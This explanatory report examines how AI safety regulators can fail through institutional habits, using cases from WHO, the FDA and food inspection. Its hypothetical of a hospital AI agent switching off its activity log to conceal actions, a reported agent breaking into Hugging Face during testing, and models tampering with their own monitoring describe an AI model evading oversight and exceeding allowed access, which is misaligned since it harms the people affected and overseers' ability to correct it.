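# How AI safety regulators can fail through institutional habits despite technical expertise

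## What AI safety regulators are and what it means for experts to fail

An AI safety regulator is a public body that works to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some have the legal power to order a company to hand over documents and to fine it if it refuses. Others, called AI safety institutes, test advanced models and advise governments, but usually cannot compel anyone to act. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

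An AI safety regulator can employ enough people who understand the technology and still fail. Debate usually focuses on whether it has enough of them, which is a fair worry, but those experts may look for the wrong dangers or accept a company's claims when they should have tested them. Sometimes they find a problem and nobody acts on it. AI safety regulators are only a few years old and few of their failures are on record, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as aviation, banking, medicine and nuclear power.

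### The main bodies and what they can compel

The European Union has gone furthest in law. According to the OECD, the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, a few months before the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force. The office supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can require a provider to produce documents and information, as it first did in late August 2026. If the answers fall short, it can then run its own evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15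 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The number of people who do this work depends on who is counted. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The larger figure covers the whole office, not just supervisors. The European Commission's page for the office lists six units, and some, such as "AI for Societal Good", appear from their names to do other work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the compliance and safety units at 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts planned for 2027. Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person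 team* (2026), gives a slightly lower figure for the safety unit than Virkkunen's.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a much better-funded AI safety institute. In September 2026, a Bloomberg columnist wrote in Mint that it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and had received a government grant of £240 million in 2025. These are press figures, not the institute's accounts. AISI has no policing power and sees models because companies choose to show them.

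The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when its name and priorities changed. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, as the non-profit SSTI noted at the time. In September 2026, a presidential order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a result. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

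Congress gave CAISI $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story also reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. No statute yet secures the center's existence, but a House committee advanced a bill in June that would, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

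Unlike these specialised bodies, sector regulators are older agencies that now deal with AI within their own fields. Britain has at least 13 with some responsibility for AI, and no single AI regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2026: the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. They have statutory powers over how organisations use AI, but none can refuse a new AI product or require that it be approved in advance. The equality commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35% cut.

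Money and legal power do not go together in this field. AISI has a large budget but cannot compel anyone to do anything. The EU office can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover, but it has about 70 people in the two units that would build the case.

### Knowing the technology and knowing the problem

Technical expertise is knowledge of how a thing works, such as how engineers train a model, what a test score measures, or how a user might get round a safeguard. A regulator's staff need this knowledge, but they also need to know which questions matter, whose claims to check and when to act. Someone who knows a great deal about models can still be poor at judging these things.

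*Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a survey of the academic literature, includes several examples from older industries. Before the American salmonella outbreak of 2009, which officially killed nine people and made 700 ill, the rules let food producers test the same batch repeatedly until a test came back clean by chance. Suppose a test misses contamination one time in ten. A producer who tests a bad batch ten times then has a 65% chance of at least one clean result (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Any food scientist could do this calculation, but the rules did not require anyone to ask how many tests the producer had run.

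Volkswagen fitted cars with a device that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators knew how to measure exhaust gas but did not repeat the measurement outside the laboratory, which would have exposed the device. In the Madoff investment fraud, regulators knew of wrongdoing but did not confront a prominent firm. Van der Heijden gives each case only a few lines and classes both as flaws in the design or implementation of regulation. The cases show that regulators can have technical knowledge and still fail, but they do not establish why these regulators failed.

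### What counts as an institutional habit

One possible reason is an institutional habit, which is a way of working that people follow without re-examining it and that persists when the staff change. One official's blind spot is not an institutional habit, because it leaves when the official leaves. A procedure that staff review every year and keep for stated reasons is not one either, even if the reasons turn out to be bad. Many habits are useful, since no office could test a model if it had to invent its method each time. A habit becomes a problem when the conditions that made it sensible have changed and nobody has checked.

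Four other causes can produce the same visible failure. The simplest is too few staff. The chair of Britain's equality commission says it would do much more on AI if it had the money, and a shortage of staff is enough to explain work left undone, without looking for a habit. Another cause is weak powers. If AISI found a model dangerous and the company released it anyway, the institute would have done everything it could.

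Political orders can look much like habit to outsiders, because both steer what staff pay attention to. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy first among CAISI's focus areas, and also included strategic competition with China. If the center's staff give less time to other dangers as a result, they are following instructions, and new instructions could reverse that shift. A failure can also be bad luck. Even a sound test with a low error rate will eventually miss something, so one miss is weak evidence about the office that ran it.

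These causes are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Extra money helps an office that is short of people, but if the office has a bad habit, the people it hires may learn it too. A shortage can also lead to a habit. An office with three testers may sensibly decide to read companies' own summaries and test nothing itself, then still only read the summaries five years later, when it has thirty testers.

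### From noticing a danger to acting on it

For a regulator to prevent harm, someone has to notice a danger, examine it, judge how serious it is, escalate it to those with authority, and get them to act. If any of these steps fails, the public remains exposed to the danger.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to maintain its computers. An engineer sees the agent switch an activity log off mid-job and back on four minutes later. She reports this to the national AI regulator, which employs capable machine-learning researchers. Her report could have no effect for any of five reasons.

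1. Nobody notices the danger. The intake form has headings for privacy, discrimination and security breaches. None fits, so the duty officer files the report as a service fault and the researchers never see it.
2. The researchers see the report, but their examination misses the behaviour. Their standard tests put one question at a time to the model, and the log goes off only in jobs that last for hours.
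3. They run longer jobs and observe the behaviour in 3 runs out of 200, then misjudge it. The company blames a faulty software tool, which it says it has repaired. The explanation is plausible and the company has been right before, so they close the file without repeating the runs.
4. One researcher is not satisfied and writes a memo warning that the agent conceals its actions. Her manager changes this to "intermittently fails to record", and the next manager up puts it ninth on a list of matters to monitor.
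5. The director reads the original memo and agrees with it. The office has never restricted a model, however, and its practice is to ask for more information first. When the company's second reply arrives, forty hospitals are using the agent.

Everyone in the example who needs to understand the model does. Most of them also behave reasonably by the standards of their office, which makes such failures hard to see from inside. Real cases are less neat. A director may send a memo back for more tests, and a judgement may change the examination. Existing bodies also differ in which steps they can take. AISI can notice, examine and judge, but it has to leave the last step to ministers or the company. The EU AI Office can, on paper, take every step.

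### What research on regulatory failure has found

Van der Heijden's review comes closest to a count of why regulators fail. He searched three databases for articles on "regulatory failure" and found 521 records, which two coders narrowed to 38 case-study articles. These cover about 40 failures on every continent but Africa. The team checked each article for 14 possible causes. Ten lay with government, such as capture (industry influence that turns regulation away from the public interest), and four with the regulated companies, such as obeying the letter of a rule while evading its purpose.

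| What the articles reported | Articles, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Shortfalls in enforcement | 18 |
| Flaws in the design of the regulation | 16 |
| Capture | 12 |
| Under-resourced regulators | 11 |
| More than one cause | 35 |
| Four or more causes | 19 |
| Causes on both the government's and the companies' side | 18 |

Only three articles in the review attribute a failure to a single cause. This is the review's firmest result, and it is a reason to doubt any account that blames habit, money or capture alone. Van der Heijden adds that failures often build up over time, which makes it exceptionally hard to say when "not a failure" became a failure.

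The counts for particular causes deserve less weight, because they reflect what researchers chose to mention about cases already labelled failures, with no comparison group of regulators that did well. Institutional habit was not among the 14 causes. The closest item on the coding list is a "too static stance", for which the review gives no figure, though habit could also explain some of the enforcement shortfalls. Van der Heijden found the set of articles too incoherent for the formal synthesis he had planned. The review also dates from February 2022, before any of the AI bodies described above existed.

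Part of the incoherence comes from the word "failure", which has no agreed definition. Some of the scholars van der Heijden cites mean that a regulation missed its goals. Others mean that the outcome was worse than having no regulation at all, and one writer on American state government means a serious departure from a legal mandate. An advisory institute with no mandate to stop anything could hardly fail in that last sense, however many dangers it overlooked. People also often call something a regulatory failure to assign blame, and van der Heijden notes that they rarely question alleged failures as hard as they question alleged successes.

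### Whether specialists would fail in this way

Writers on AI safety disagree about how far this applies to them and their colleagues. In one online exchange, the pessimist expected AI oversight to resemble the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. On this view, some agency will come to oversee advanced AI and will apply the one tool it knows how to use, partly because doing so justifies its staff's jobs. The pessimist reasoned that governing bodies do what rewards them, and that careerists gradually move in over a couple of decades. A department inside a large AI company could change in the same way.

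The other writer, a sceptic, thought this did not match the people who work on AI governance, and would be surprised if government officials were far less competent than their counterparts in think tanks. The sceptic generally distrusted explanations in which a small group of people, working full time on a problem, go enormously wrong by the standard of their own goals, and thought it just as possible that institutions would try terrible policies, notice the problem, and fix them. The pessimist admitted that the description was unfair to the FDA, and the sceptic admitted being unable to explain the agency's decisions.

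The sceptic's argument is stronger against the claim that regulators fail because officials are foolish than against the claim that they fail through habit, since habits can cause failure even when no official is foolish. Self-correction also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and van der Heijden reports that failures which cause no crisis may go unnoticed for a long time.

The pessimist's claim is strongest for agencies that are decades old. It resembles the life cycle of regulatory agencies that the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed in 1955. In his account, a new agency attracts enthusiasts and has political backing. As both fade, it relies more on cooperation with the industry, until it adopts the industry's values. Van der Heijden notes that critics have called the theory unrealistically predictive. But if it is even roughly right, today's AI bodies are in their best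 years, and their good conduct now is weak evidence of how they will behave in 2040.

### Why proposals begin with hiring

Most proposals for stronger AI oversight start by calling for more experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models in the EU by 2030. IFP, an American think tank, urges Congress to increase CAISI's funding and pay for talent pipelines. It compares the total cost to that of one F-35A fighter jet.

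The shortage of experts is real. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office, at an earlier stage of its growth, had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join. A shortage is also easy to count, whereas people inside an office seldom recognize its habits as habits. Hiring provokes little opposition, since a legislature can fund it without deciding what the regulator may forbid. Even OpenAI, whose models CAISI would test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

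Hiring technical staff is probably necessary, because staff who cannot run an evaluation are badly placed to question a company's, but van der Heijden's counts suggest that it will often not be enough. Eleven of the articles in his set mention under-resourced regulators, and only three in the set name a single cause, so at least eight of the eleven also name another cause. He also describes regulatory systems, such as those for complex building regulations, that closed themselves off from outside input and stopped learning, partly because they had relied for years on a handful of in-house technical experts.

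A few proposals are more specific about what new capacity is for. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain, two other organisations and a number of researchers pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the results companies report from their own evaluations.

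## How training, legal categories and available tools decide which risks are seen

A regulator that hires experts also takes on the habits of the fields that trained them. Someone who has spent ten years looking for security holes in software will be good at finding more, but may be slow to notice that nurses have stopped checking the software's advice. The law an office enforces has a similar effect, because staff spend their days on whatever it requires them to classify. A danger that no existing test measures is also hard to put in a report.

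### Trained incapacity

The economist Thorstein Veblen used the phrase "trained incapacity" in the early twentieth century, and the sociologist Robert Merton took it up in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy to describe how people's abilities can become blind spots. He gave the example of chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and still come when a farmer rings the same bell to call them to slaughter. Merton thought officials could make the same mistake by continuing to use methods that had served them well after conditions had changed.

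More training in their own field should help staff who miss a danger because they know too little, but it won't help if that training is why they miss it. In such cases of trained incapacity, people from another field may spot the danger early from the same evidence. Trained incapacity is therefore a likely explanation when outsiders raise the alarm and insiders know about their evidence but dismiss it because it does not fit their own field's idea of proper method. The idea is easy to abuse, because anyone whose advice an expert has rejected can blame the expert's training, even when the advice was wrong.

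### The World Health Organization and airborne COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) was slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. It can advise governments but not compel them, so its powers are closer to an AI safety institute's than to those of a regulator that can impose fines.

The dispute was about the size of the exhaled particles that carry most infections. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, while smaller aerosols float and can build up in a closed room. If droplets carry most infections, people should keep their distance, wash their hands and clean surfaces. If aerosols do, people also need ventilation, better-fitting masks and less time in crowded rooms. In February 2020, WHO released a video telling the public that the droplets travel only about a metre and that handwashing was the most effective protection. A month later it posted a fact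 check on Twitter saying that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne".

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces this position to Charles Chapin, an American public health official who published an influential book in 1910. Chapin wanted people to avoid contact with the sick, and found that he could not persuade them while they believed disease drifted through the air. He saw little evidence for airborne infection and concluded that his profession could discard it as a working hypothesis. He also attributed the ease of infection at close range to droplets. But aerosols are densest near the person who breathes them out, as smoke is near a smoker, so both theories predict that infection is easier at close range.

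Later researchers built Chapin's assumption into their studies. In one American military study, Alexander Langmuir and his collaborators reduced crowding in barracks, and illness fell. They took this as support for droplet transmission because they expected crowding to make no difference to an airborne disease. A numerical error also persisted in WHO documents, which put the boundary between falling droplets and floating aerosols at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) instead of the correct figure of about 100, which the engineer William Wells had published in 1934. Jimenez and colleagues think that people in the 1960s confused this boundary with the size below which particles can reach the deepest part of the lung, which is about 5 microns and matters for tuberculosis. Much larger particles can still float.

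WHO took its advice on prevention largely from an expert group on infection control. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, found that most of its members were hospital clinicians who had specialist training in infectious diseases and were strongly committed to evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised controlled trials above other kinds of study. That ranking works well for deciding whether a drug cures people, but it is less useful for working out how a virus crossed a room during choir practice, where the best evidence is a reconstruction of where people stood and what they touched. The clinicians may also have underestimated the airborne risk because of where they worked. Jimenez and colleagues note that many infection-control scientists work in modern hospitals whose ventilation already removes much of that risk.

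The outsiders were mostly engineers, chemists and physicists. According to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, 36 experts petitioned WHO on 1 April 2020. WHO staff replied two weeks later that airborne spread was mainly limited to procedures such as inserting a tube into a patient's windpipe. In July, 238 scientists published an open letter. Within days, WHO issued a scientific brief in which it acknowledged the aerosol studies but called them flawed. One member of the expert group told a reporter that most of the signatories were "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies" who lacked a broad understanding of how disease spreads.

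WHO's position then changed in stages, mostly without public explanation. The dates below come from Jimenez and colleagues.

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | COVID-19 is not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible but unlikely |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps control the virus, with no reason given for the new advice |
| April 2021 | Spread through aerosols is important (WHO avoids the word "airborne") |
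| December 2021 | Airborne spread is important at both short and long range |

### Was the early evidence too uncertain?

In August 2020, members of the expert group published their own case in *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators* (Conly, Seto and colleagues). They pointed out that each infected person passed the virus to between two and three others, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, a classic airborne disease. They cited a 15-hour flight on which an infected passenger apparently infected nobody. In one hospital, a coughing patient spent 35 hours on an open ward, exposing 71 staff and 49 other patients, without causing a detected infection. Nobody had yet grown live virus from an air sample.

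Greenhalgh and colleagues unfairly call the sources behind this paper "remarkably sparse". They list one family, one hospital case and one flight, but Conly and colleagues also drew on an outbreak in a German dialysis unit, on the ward just described, and on two months of records from four hospitals in Calgary.

Their inferences were weaker than their collection of cases. Tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19, so a low rate of spread does not rule out airborne infection. Infected people also vary widely in how much virus they breathe out. Suppose one patient in ten releases enough to infect a room. Three incidents chosen at random would then all look harmless about 73% of the time (0.9³), even if the disease were entirely airborne.

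Later laboratory work has left some questions open. A December 2020 review of 24 studies, *Assessment of Air Contamination by SARS-CoV-2 in Hospital Settings*, found viral genetic material in 17% of air samples taken close to patients, but live virus in only 9% of the cultures attempted. *Viral cultures for assessing airborne infectiousness of SARS-CoV-2* (Onakpoya, Plüddemann and colleagues, 2025), whose last author is Conly, found live virus in 14% of cultures across 26 studies, and no study that conclusively demonstrated a chain of airborne infection. Jimenez and colleagues object to this standard of proof because researchers have not met it for measles, chickenpox or tuberculosis, all of which are accepted as airborne.

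The defence therefore works for part of what WHO did. In early 2020 WHO could reasonably have told the public that it was uncertain how the virus spread, but that uncertainty did not justify announcing that the virus was not airborne, or demanding far stronger proof for aerosols than for droplets. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, said as she left the post that the organisation should have acknowledged aerosols "much earlier, based on the available evidence", according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*. Her view carries weight because she was criticising her own organisation. Greenhalgh is an author of both academic accounts, and some of her co-authors on the second campaigned in the dispute, so the two accounts are less independent than they look.

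Training was probably not the only cause. Jimenez and colleagues also mention the cost of ventilation, a wish to avoid panic, and embarrassment at having called the airborne theory misinformation. High-grade masks were scarce, which gave officials a reason to prefer the theory that required fewer of them. Quebec is a useful check on the shortage explanation because its public health director forbade nurses to wear such masks for most tasks in June 2020, and the nurses' union said there was no shortage. The health minister later confirmed that supplies were sufficient.

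On 9 March 2020, Japan's government asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, while admitting that the evidence was incomplete. The adviser behind this policy was a doctor who had spent years working for WHO, so medical training did not stop him from seeing the danger. He and a mathematician studied clusters of cases and found that a tiny proportion of infected people caused about 80% of later infections. Japan's public health officers were also used to tracing tuberculosis patients' contacts backwards to find where the patients had caught it, a routine that happened to suit the new disease.

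KFF Health News reported that, after mistakes during the pandemic, WHO convened about 50 experts, including aerosol scientists, to study the question for two years. Bringing the disciplines together earlier might have helped, although Greenhalgh and colleagues cannot show that it would have changed the decision.

The comparison with AI is incomplete, since no AI body has a century-old doctrine to defend. But one field can set the standard of evidence for another without such a doctrine. An institute staffed mainly by machine-learning researchers could require a repeatable test result before taking a warning seriously. If teachers warned that their pupils were growing dependent on a chatbot, testing the model alone might never produce such a result. This is a prediction, and the WHO case is a reason to watch for it.

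### The AI Act's product-safety model

Law can narrow attention in a similar way, because it supplies the categories that officials work with. When EU legislators wrote the AI Act, they adapted the framework already used for lifts, toys and medical devices. Under it, a maker first states the product's "intended purpose", which largely determines which rules apply. For instance, software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment.

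The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the legal requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, the maker can do this without an outside inspector. Requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy are vague, so European standards bodies write detailed technical specifications, called harmonised standards, for how to meet them. Companies often participate heavily in this work. If a maker follows the standards, authorities presume that the product complies with the requirements those standards cover.

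This suits the recruitment tool fairly well, because it has one job and a known kind of customer, and an assessor can measure how often it rejects qualified people. Even for this tool, the method depends on finished standards, and their lateness was one of the Commission's main reasons for seeking a delay. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

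A general-purpose model fits much less well. The Act defines such models by their generality and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, so asking what one is for does not produce a useful answer. Legislators recognised this during negotiations and added separate duties for these models. Providers of the most capable ones must also assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Fortune (2026). A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about such a risk. The EU therefore noticed and partly corrected the limits of its inherited approach, which is evidence against the idea that officials cannot see past a legal category.

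The EU AI Act defines one of its legal categories, models with systemic risk, partly by a quantity that is easy to count. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, although the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. An American executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected that the American threshold left out every system in operation when the order appeared. It also argued that risk depends closely on where people use a system. A computing threshold is easy to apply and probably picks out many of the most capable models, but regulators can't tell from it whether a hospital or a games company is using them.

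Agents are harder still. Suppose an office buys an AI agent to manage calendars, and a manager asks it to shortlist job applicants. On paper, an organisation that uses a general system for a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties under the Act. But the office did not build the agent and is badly placed to assess its conformity. It may not even know what the manager asked for.

Harm can also occur before a product is on sale. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a test, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The Act generally exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, so whether it covers such an incident is open to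 argument. The AI Office does not seem to have ignored the problem. A few weeks later, it reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cybersecurity risks and what stops their models from taking unsanctioned actions, according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026).

The Act also borrows from consumer law. It requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the idea of obviousness comes from the "average consumer" in EU consumer protection law. A label makes sense if the danger is that people mistake a machine for a person, but Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface pointed out that AI can persuade people who know they are talking to a machine. An official who checks labels could find every company compliant without learning how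 many users a chatbot has misled.

### How the FDA compares new AI devices with old ones

The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as medicines, has far more experience approving AI than any of the new bodies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts over 1,250 authorised AI devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology. Published tallies of the agency's list suggest that about 97% of the devices on it came through a route called 510(k).

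Under 510(k), a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and its technology must be the same or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness. Companies often show equivalence with laboratory measurements or stored patient data, without a new clinical trial. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor can use the De Novo route instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

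Comparing a new product with an earlier one affects what reviewers ask. If a company submits software that spots strokes on brain scans, reviewers will naturally ask whether it finds them as accurately as the earlier product did. Hospitals also want to know whether patients do better when doctors use it, but the company can establish equivalence without answering that question. The earlier product may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

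Two 2025 papers in *JAMA Health Forum* examined AI devices authorised by the FDA. John Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found that nearly half did not state the design of the supporting study. Only six reported a randomised trial. Branden Lee and colleagues looked at 950 devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and Lee and colleagues associated these early recalls with a lack of clinical validation.

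These findings raise concerns about the evidence, but they do not establish that the 510(k) comparison caused the recalls. Public summaries can omit studies that reviewers saw. About 6% of the devices in Lee's sample were recalled, but it is difficult to compare that figure with the rate for similar devices that faced stricter review, because almost no AI devices did. A recall also shows that somebody found the fault and acted. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong for similar reasons, citing its public database of adverse events and its power to withdraw a device, though the ratings are one author's judgement.

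Rost also notes that the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices, which produce new text or images. Most of the devices on its list do one narrow task, often with an algorithm that stays fixed after approval. A chatbot that discusses any symptom has no obvious predecessor and no short list of correct outputs. The FDA has begun to adapt, for example by letting companies agree with it in advance on how a device may change after approval. It is not yet known whether that will be enough for generative systems.

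### Which agency gets the job

Legislators who want AI oversight quickly often give it to an existing agency, which has offices, lawyers and established powers. A new agency can take years to set up. The AI Now Institute adds that a new agency needs boundaries with all the others, which may mean moving staff and responsibilities between them. The drawback of using an existing agency is that it has its own idea of what counts as a problem.

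New York is placing its office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The department has useful experience examining powerful companies' internal controls and demanding their records, but that experience might also lead it to treat well-kept paperwork as proof that a model is safe. Nobody can observe the benefit or the harm until the law is in force.

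California gave a similar task to a very different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Under SB 53, a 2025 law, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Emergency officials are good at getting help to a place where something has gone wrong, but they have less practice with minor reports that are alarming only when taken together, such as five companies each finding that a model has tampered with its own monitoring. The office's first public summary of the reports is not due until 2027, so it is too soon to tell whether this inexperience matters. California could compensate for it by having AI specialists read the reports.

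The United States reportedly used a third kind of authority, export controls, in 2026. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, mentions that American export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its cyber abilities. It gives no date, agency or legal order, and one passing mention is weak evidence for such a large claim. Even if the account is right, it doesn't show how using export law affected officials' view of AI risk. Export law mainly concerns which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, so officials who rely on it could neglect harm that the same model might do at home. They might equally have used it because it was the fastest power available, while other officials examined the domestic danger.

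The three examples show how differently governments can classify the same technology, but they do not yet show that the choice of agency has caused anyone to miss a danger. A fair test would need several years of cases, including reported incidents that each agency decided not to pursue.

### Should the EU AI Office concentrate on a few dangers?

The EU AI Office has to choose what to examine first, and its advisers and critics disagree about how narrow its focus should be. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She wants it to consider the full range of risks and not set its priorities by the headlines.

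Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, told Soares that the office should concentrate mainly on companies, using its limited enforcement staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She saw cyber risk as one possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot". Both she and Lazaro Cabrera reject the idea that the most recent incident should determine priorities, though Lazaro Cabrera is worried about too much attention to loss of control and Touzet about too little.

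It made sense for the office to begin with cyber risk because the Hugging Face break-in had just happened, companies already had records that the office could request, and software attacks can spread quickly. A small team that tried to examine every danger at once might examine all of them badly. But a regulator that follows incidents may overlook dangers that give less warning. Small cyberattacks are common and often come before large ones, while the first clear sign that a model has helped someone make a biological weapon could be the attack itself.

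The delay to the high-risk rules strengthens Lazaro Cabrera's warning. An applicant whom recruitment software wrongly rejects cannot rely on those rules until December 2027. National authorities will enforce most of them, so the AI Office could not close the gap alone. But if the office also leaves discrimination aside, fewer officials will be looking for it. Other laws, including those on data protection and equal treatment, still apply.

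The reported August requests suggest that the office did start with cyber risk and unsanctioned behaviour. But one round of letters, sent weeks after a major incident, is too little evidence to tell whether this was a considered priority or the beginning of a habit. It would help if the office recorded which dangers it had set aside, why, and when it would look at them again.

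## How inspections and tests turn into routines

Once an agency knows which dangers it is looking for, it usually writes a procedure for finding them. The procedure lets a new inspector do roughly what an experienced one would do, and two restaurants with equally dirty kitchens should get the same result. It also helps the agency in court. American judges can overturn an agency's decision if they find it arbitrary, so an official who treats one company differently from its rivals has to be able to explain why. A standard test is much easier to defend than one an official devised for a single company.

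Routines can also make inspectors better at their job. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Lee and Jin's study of inspections from July 2003 to June 2009, found that the device led inspectors to detect 11% more violations. They presumably knew most of the rules already, but it is easy to forget one in a busy kitchen.

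### How a procedure replaces its purpose

Goal displacement occurs when officials treat following a procedure as the aim and forget its original purpose. Merton described this in the 1940 essay that also discussed trained incapacity. He argued that a bureaucracy teaches officials to value its rules because it needs them to be reliable, but that some come to value the rules for their own sake, even when a rule obstructs the organisation's purpose.

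Inspections can turn into routines without anyone acting in bad faith. A food agency exists to prevent illness, but it can't count the people who stayed well because of an inspection, so a manager might set a target of 20 inspections a week instead. An inspector who spends a whole day in one worrying kitchen will then miss the target. If a restaurant later poisons its customers, an inspector who filled in every line of the form is less likely to be blamed than one who skipped half of it to follow a hunch. New staff notice that the inspectors who complete their forms get promoted, and they learn to work the same way.

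In their 1988 article *Organizational Learning*, Barbara Levitt and James March described another way organisations get stuck, the competency trap. An organisation gets good results from an inferior method, so it keeps using the method and becomes more skilled at it, but never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Suppose an office's familiar test finds 60 of every 100 faults. A new test would find only 50 in the first month, while staff are still learning it, but 80 after a year of practice. An office that tries both for a month will keep the old test, and its own figures will support the decision. Reminding staff of their purpose would not help, because they may already care a great deal about finding faults.

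### What changes when an inspector returns

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compared Florida inspectors returning to a restaurant with inspectors seeing it for the first time. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They ruled out regulatory capture and the agency's timing of rotations as explanations, and concluded that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. Restaurants also seemed to learn what a particular inspector cared about and to concentrate on that.

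Jin and Lee inferred inspectors' attention from the number of violations the inspectors recorded. This measure is ambiguous because a low count can mean that either the inspector was careless or the kitchen was clean. George Ball, who studies inspections of medical device factories, told Today's Medical Developments that he and his colleagues used product recalls as their measure because a recall is "hard to manipulate".

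*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined seven years of FDA records, which covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Inspection results generally predicted later recalls reliably, but they became less reliable as the investigator gained experience of the plant. The risk of a recall was 21% higher on an investigator's second visit than on the first, and 57% higher on the third, whatever the inspection found.

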